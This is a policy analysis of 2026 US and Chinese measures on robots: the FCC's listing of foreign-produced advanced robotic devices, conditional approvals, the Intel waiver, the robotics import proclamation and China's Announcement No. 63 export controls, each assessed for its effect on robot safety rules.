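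Robotics has hubs too. Nvidia supplies the onboard computers for many Chinese makers, China supplies magnets and many of the joints, and each maker's servers are a small hub that its robots send data to. American security agencies' complaints about foreign robots closely match the two effects. In the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), they warn of a "supply chain vulnerability" (a chokepoint) and of data that outsiders could use to watch Americans (a panopticon).

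The American response uses access to the country's market as leverage, rather than control of a hub. The EU also uses its market to get exporters to follow its rules, but it sets requirements that exporters can meet. Whether the American and Chinese measures produce safety rules depends on what they require.

### Which robots the FCC refuses

The listing covers "advanced robotic devices", a term that Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains. The robot must move along the ground and work at a distance from a person, acting on commands or sensor data. It must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation. Humanoids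 and robot dogs easily meet this test, and so do many robot vacuums, as Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* notes.

Fixed factory arms, surgical robots and some mobility aids are exempt. Drones and connected cars come under separate rules. A heavy factory arm can injure a worker at least as badly as a humanoid, so the exemptions don't match the danger of injury.

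Nothing in the definition concerns force, speed or stability, so a humanoid that kneels when someone presses the emergency stop gets the same treatment as one that collapses. A robot without a fast network connection falls outside the definition, so a designer could avoid the listing by leaving the connection out. Such a robot would be harder to hijack, but it couldn't use a large model in the cloud, and someone would have to install its security fixes by hand.

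### Place of production

In the listing, "foreign" describes the robot, whatever the nationality of its maker. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it would qualify as a domestic product under the rules for federal purchasing. To qualify, most manufactured goods must be made in the United States, with American parts making up more than 65% of the cost of their components. Robots that an American company builds in Mexico therefore count as foreign-produced, just as Unitree's do.

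Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* notes that a robot designed by a foreign company but produced in the United States may escape the ban. In principle, Unitree could license a humanoid design to a factory in Ohio, and the robots built there could keep the speed limits Unitree chose in Hangzhou.

As after any listing, models authorized earlier stay on sale, so the listing could keep out a safer version of the same robot. For example, if ISO publishes its standard for balancing robots in 2028 and a Chinese maker adds a separate safety controller to comply, the improved robot would be a new model, which the FCC must refuse to authorize. The old one, without the controller, could still be on sale.

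The listing also does not bar federal agencies from buying or using foreign robots, according to the FCC, though other procurement rules may. This is hard to reconcile with a finding that the machines pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

### Approval in return for a factory

A maker can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which exempts one robot or a whole class of them. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. The department has set itself no deadline for answering, and its decisions are final.

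According to Morgan Lewis, a company applying must name every owner with at least 5% of its equity and give its directors' nationalities. It must list all the robot's parts with their countries of origin, and identify who owns the design and who issues the software updates. It must also explain why it doesn't already build the robot in the United States and submit a dated plan for doing so that covers spending, hiring and factory floor space. The company must then report its progress to the department every quarter.

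None of these items concerns how the robot behaves around people. The maker doesn't have to submit a stopping time, a force measurement or a record of falls. The question about software updates comes closest, because the answer would identify who could later change a speed limit. The Department of War decides alone, without the agencies that deal with workplace injuries or consumer products.

A safety condition would be easy to add here, because the applicant is already opening its files to the government and has a strong reason to agree. The department already requires a floor plan and could just as easily require a test report on emergency stops.

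### The Intel waiver

On 22 October 2026 the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a listed robot. It went to Intel, the American chipmaker, for vehicles that carry materials around its semiconductor plants. EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) reports that the vehicles have been in use for more than 20 years. Intel said it had found no proven American replacement and that switching would take years. It was not sure the listing covered the vehicles and requested the waiver as a precaution.

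The waiver lets Intel use, maintain and modify the vehicles for a year. According to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026), the FCC granted it to prevent "potential disruptions" in chip manufacturing for Intel's customers. The FCC's reason did not concern the safety of the people working beside the vehicles.

The case shows how a maker might get permission to strengthen a weak knee or add a safety controller to a robot already on sale. According to *Covered List Roundup*, the case is a sign that the FCC will keep considering such requests while it works on permanent rules for older equipment. But a humanoid maker couldn't cite the nation's chip supply to justify its request, and would have to persuade the FCC that preventing injuries was reason enough.

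In July the FCC's engineers had cited one safety reason, the "continued safe operation" of existing devices, for letting older robots keep receiving software updates. But they set no standard for safe operation.

That same October the FCC barred two products because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei. A new rule excludes any device with certain components made by a company that the Covered List names, wherever the device comes from. The list names Huawei but not Unitree, so the rule doesn't apply to a Unitree joint inside an American robot. The joint would still count against the 65% requirement.

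### The proclamation on factory robots

A separate Commerce Department investigation covers the fixed arms that the FCC left out. The department opened it in September 2025 to examine imports of robots and industrial machinery, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined its scope broadly enough to include most programmable, computer-controlled machines. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics* (2025) lists, among the factors to consider, whether foreigners could "weaponize the capabilities or attributes" of the machines, so officials are now using Farrell and Newman's vocabulary, or something very like it.

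President Trump signed the resulting proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (The White House, 2026), on 28 October 2026. It finds that the imports threaten national security but sets no tariffs. According to Stan's *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (2026), the commerce secretary and the trade representative must instead negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, the president may turn to tariffs, quotas, fees or a program to encourage investment in American production.

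The government's main argument is that the country needs these machines to build ships, aircraft and munitions but doesn't make enough of them. The proclamation also mentions safety risks in components from unnamed foreign entities, but it doesn't define a safe component, and a tariff would raise the price of safe and dangerous robot arms alike. Higher prices for new arms could also keep older ones, built to earlier safety standards, in use for longer.

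Industry mostly read the proclamation as a promise of support. 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026), a Taiwanese report, cites Brendan Schulman, who once ran DJI's geofencing work and now handles policy at Boston Dynamics, as seeing a strong signal that the government would back a domestic supply chain. Robert Little, former head of robot strategy at Novanta, worried most about parts, because the United States makes too few sensors, actuators and precision gears. An American factory that had to import these parts to make robot arms would still face the same chokepoint.

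### China's Announcement No. 63

China's measure, Announcement No. 63 of the commerce ministry and the customs administration (2026), came on 30 November. It controls robots, joints, software and technology. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the thresholds in this table.

| Feature | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
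| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Radio set or satellite link | Any | Any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A note under the thresholds exempts most humanoids, because it excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can join together into a controlled machine. A 90-kilogram humanoid therefore needs no licence under the robot entry, but a robot dog of the same weight does. Unitree's B2, an industrial robot dog, also appears to need a licence, because its advertised top speed is more than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h).

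Unitree's small R1 humanoid is exempt from China's export licence requirement because it has two legs, and it would be exempt even at three times its weight. Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), which relied on other news reports, wrongly attributes the exemption to the robot weighing less than 30 kilograms. Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, describes the rule correctly.

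The entry for joints has a similar limit, because it applies only to joints designed specifically for the controlled robots. It covers integrated joints that can deliver more than 200 newton-metres of torque, enough to hold 20 kilograms at the end of a one-metre arm, and more than 100 newton-metres for each kilogram of their own weight. Unitree advertises about 360 newton-metres for the knee of its H1 humanoid, but the knee probably needs no licence if the company designed it for the H1. If the same joint also went into a robot dog, the exporter would have to show which robot it was for.

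The software and technology entries have no exemption for two legs. They cover everything "specially designed" for legged robots of any type, and the announcement counts any robot that moves on one or more legs. The software entry lists robot operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. The technology entry lists ten fields:

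- the design of robot arms
- dexterous hands
- smart compliant joints, which give way under pressure
- sensors of several kinds
- methods for combining their readings
- control of motion and handling
- decisions about tasks
- interaction with people
- positioning and navigation
- the coordination of groups of robots

The only exemption is for motion and handling control used in basic research.

Engineers rely on several of these fields to make robots safer. Compliant joints soften collisions, better touch sensors let a hand detect that it is crushing something, and research on how robots interact with people includes how to stop for them. A foreign maker that wants to license such technology from a Chinese company will need Beijing's permission.

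### Updates and standards meetings

Announcement No. 63 doesn't explain how its software entry applies to a humanoid that is itself exempt. Every G1 ships with an operating system and motion software designed for a legged robot. Read literally, the entry could require a licence for that software even though the robot needs none. Export regimes often exempt software that only runs an uncontrolled product, but this announcement doesn't, so exporters will have to ask whether they need a licence.

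Software updates raise the same difficulty. If Unitree discovers in January that G1s in Germany can fall without warning, the corrected balance software might count as a controlled export. The American government dealt with this risk on the day of its listing by allowing updates. China's commerce ministry has until 29 December to do something similar, and a general permission for safety and security fixes would solve the problem.

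Export controls could also hinder work on safety standards. Chinese law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever it happens. A Unitree engineer who shows an ISO working group how the company's balance controller recovers from a push would be describing motion control technology to foreigners, and might need a licence if that technology is controlled. American engineers faced similar uncertainty in 5G meetings after the United States restricted Huawei, and Washington eventually wrote an exception for standards work. Without a similar exception from Beijing, the companies with the most recorded robot falls may share less of that evidence with the people writing the safety rule on falls.

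One Chinese customs requirement could unintentionally help safety. An exporter whose robot falls just short of an export-control threshold must declare it as uncontrolled and state its actual specifications. Customs may hold the shipment if it doubts the declaration. This gives the Chinese government a record of how heavy and fast many exported robots are, though not of how quickly they stop.

The thresholds may also lead makers to change some machines. DJI built drones at 249 grams to stay under a weight threshold, and a maker could likewise cap the export version of a robot dog at 19 km/h. That would be slower than the version sold in China, but more than ten times the 0.5 metres per second (1.8 km/h) that the voluntary Chinese standard recommends for humanoids near people.

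### What each government says, and how well it fits

The Chinese commerce ministry says the listed items have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls meet international non-proliferation obligations. It promises to approve applications that meet the requirements and says it told its dialogue partners in advance (Yan, 2026, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*).

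The robot thresholds fit this explanation well, because operation at −30°C, satellite links and a 15-kilometre range matter more to an army than to a shopping centre. The software and technology lists fit it less well, because they apply equally to scout robots and to humanoids that perform tea ceremonies. Those lists seem more designed to protect a commercial lead. The exemption for two-legged machines covers the humanoids that AgiBot and Unitree want to sell abroad.

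According to Modern Robotics, Ars Technica suggested that the controls may be a response to American measures but quoted no Chinese official saying so. The suggestion is plausible because China had threatened retaliation after the July listing.

The American case for the listing is stronger on dependence than on security. The security failures behind it were real, but they are a reason to test each robot's security, and the listing depends only on where the robot was built. A country that gets nearly all its humanoids from one rival can lose its supply in a trade dispute, however well the robots are built. China's announcement four months after the listing made that risk more plausible.

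The usual objection is that the ban takes effect before alternatives are available. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, a commentary from a think tank that favors the listing's aims, concedes that American makers may find the 65% requirement very hard to meet in the short run. It calls for the Department of War to publish clear criteria that American makers could meet by assembling at home, buying from allied suppliers and planning a move to domestic parts. These criteria would allow a joint from Japan but would not cover the joint's force limit.

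### Unitree, the laboratories and the American makers

Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after the Chinese announcement. Modern Robotics, citing CNBC, notes that Chinese markets were falling generally that morning, so the announcement may not explain the whole drop. Since the robot entry exempts Unitree's humanoids, the company is probably more exposed through its industrial robot dogs and licences for software.

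The American listing may hurt Unitree more over time. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell 60% to 70% from a year earlier after DJI was listed, even though shops could still sell older models. The comparison is imperfect because the law named DJI, and no comparable ban names Unitree. But each new Unitree model now needs an approval that depends on an American factory.

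American laboratories can keep the robots they have and buy models that already hold an authorization, but they will lose access to the next version. This particularly affects safety research, because much of the recent work on stopping a humanoid used a G1, including the Siemens work cell and the software that predicts whether a stop will succeed. Researchers can switch to a much more expensive American robot or keep using the current G1 while Unitree sells improved versions elsewhere. If they keep the current G1, their findings will gradually stop describing the robots that people abroad work beside. The Chinese exemption for basic research covers only motion and handling control, so a university that wants a Chinese simulator may also have to wait for a licence.

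The difficulty for American makers is the price of actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints. Modern Robotics, citing Ars Technica, reports that Morgan Stanley estimated the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 in China in 2025 and about $58,000 on average elsewhere. The non-Chinese actuators alone cost nearly twice as much as the average whole humanoid sold in the first half of 2026.

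Suppose a company in Texas buys the Chinese set and gets every other part in the United States. To keep foreign parts below 35% of the total cost, it would have to spend at least about $63,000 on parts ($22,000 / 0.35), including about $41,000 on American ones. A company trying to build a cheap robot can't do that, so it has to buy joints elsewhere or apply for an approval. It may also be able to avoid the parts requirement, because federal purchasing rules generally waive it for goods already on the commercial market. Policy Gradients argues that the FCC should rule out this exception because it would favor established makers over start-ups.

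Tesla is in the same position with Optimus, which uses many Chinese parts. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for some rare-earth magnets, and Elon Musk told investors that the resulting shortage had affected Optimus. He said that, as a condition of the licence, China wanted assurances that Tesla wouldn't use the magnets for military purposes.

The force limit and the response to lost commands come with a robot's joints, so switching joint suppliers can unintentionally change how the robot behaves. The FCC's test covers only a joint's cost and origin.

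### Chips as the matching lever

American limits on AI chips are the closest counterpart to China's robot controls. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. The 2023 version of the rule is based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of chip area, much as China's controls are based on a joint's torque and its torque per kilogram.

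Nvidia designed its chips to stay within the limits, as drone makers did with their drones. It sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips, until the 2023 rule covered that too. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had obtained enough H800s to train the model that made it famous. Washington has tightened and loosened the limits several times since, and in mid-November 2026 it moved to curb Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, Modern Robotics reports.

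Limits on chip exports have probably helped American laboratories keep their lead, and with it their chance to set safety rules for robots, such as how to handle hot coffee near toddlers. They haven't given the United States a say in the rules that Chinese models follow. No chip licence is known to require the buyer to test a model for dangerous answers. A Chinese laboratory short of chips may even have to cut back on safety testing, which needs the same chips as training.

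If Washington also cut off exports to China of the small computers used in robots, such as Nvidia's Jetson modules, Chinese makers would turn to domestic chips and have less reason to use Nvidia's robot model, GR00T. The United States would then lose one of the few ways an American company's choices affect Chinese robots.

### Licences that came with conditions

Supplier countries can attach rules about conduct to their export licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export most of the world's reactor technology, agreed in 1992 to sell only to countries that let international inspectors check all their nuclear sites. It makes exceptions for the recognized nuclear powers and, since 2008, for India. Members include the United States, Russia and, since 2004, China, so rivalry didn't prevent the arrangement. These rivals shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries,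 and the inspectors didn't work for any of them.

The United States briefly tried something similar with AI. A January 2025 rule would have let approved data-centre companies import large numbers of chips if they met security requirements for their buildings, their staff and the trained parameters of their models. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, two days before companies had to comply.

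Either government could attach a robot safety condition in the same way. A Chinese export licence could require robots sold abroad to meet the mandatory humanoid standards now under discussion, which would otherwise apply to them only if the buyer's contract required it. The two-legged exemption would have to be removed first. Without a new law, the Department of War could ask applicants for the test results that ISO's standard for balancing robots will eventually require. The result would still depend on whether either country trusted tests run in the other's laboratories. The nuclear suppliers avoided that problem only by having an international agency do the checking.
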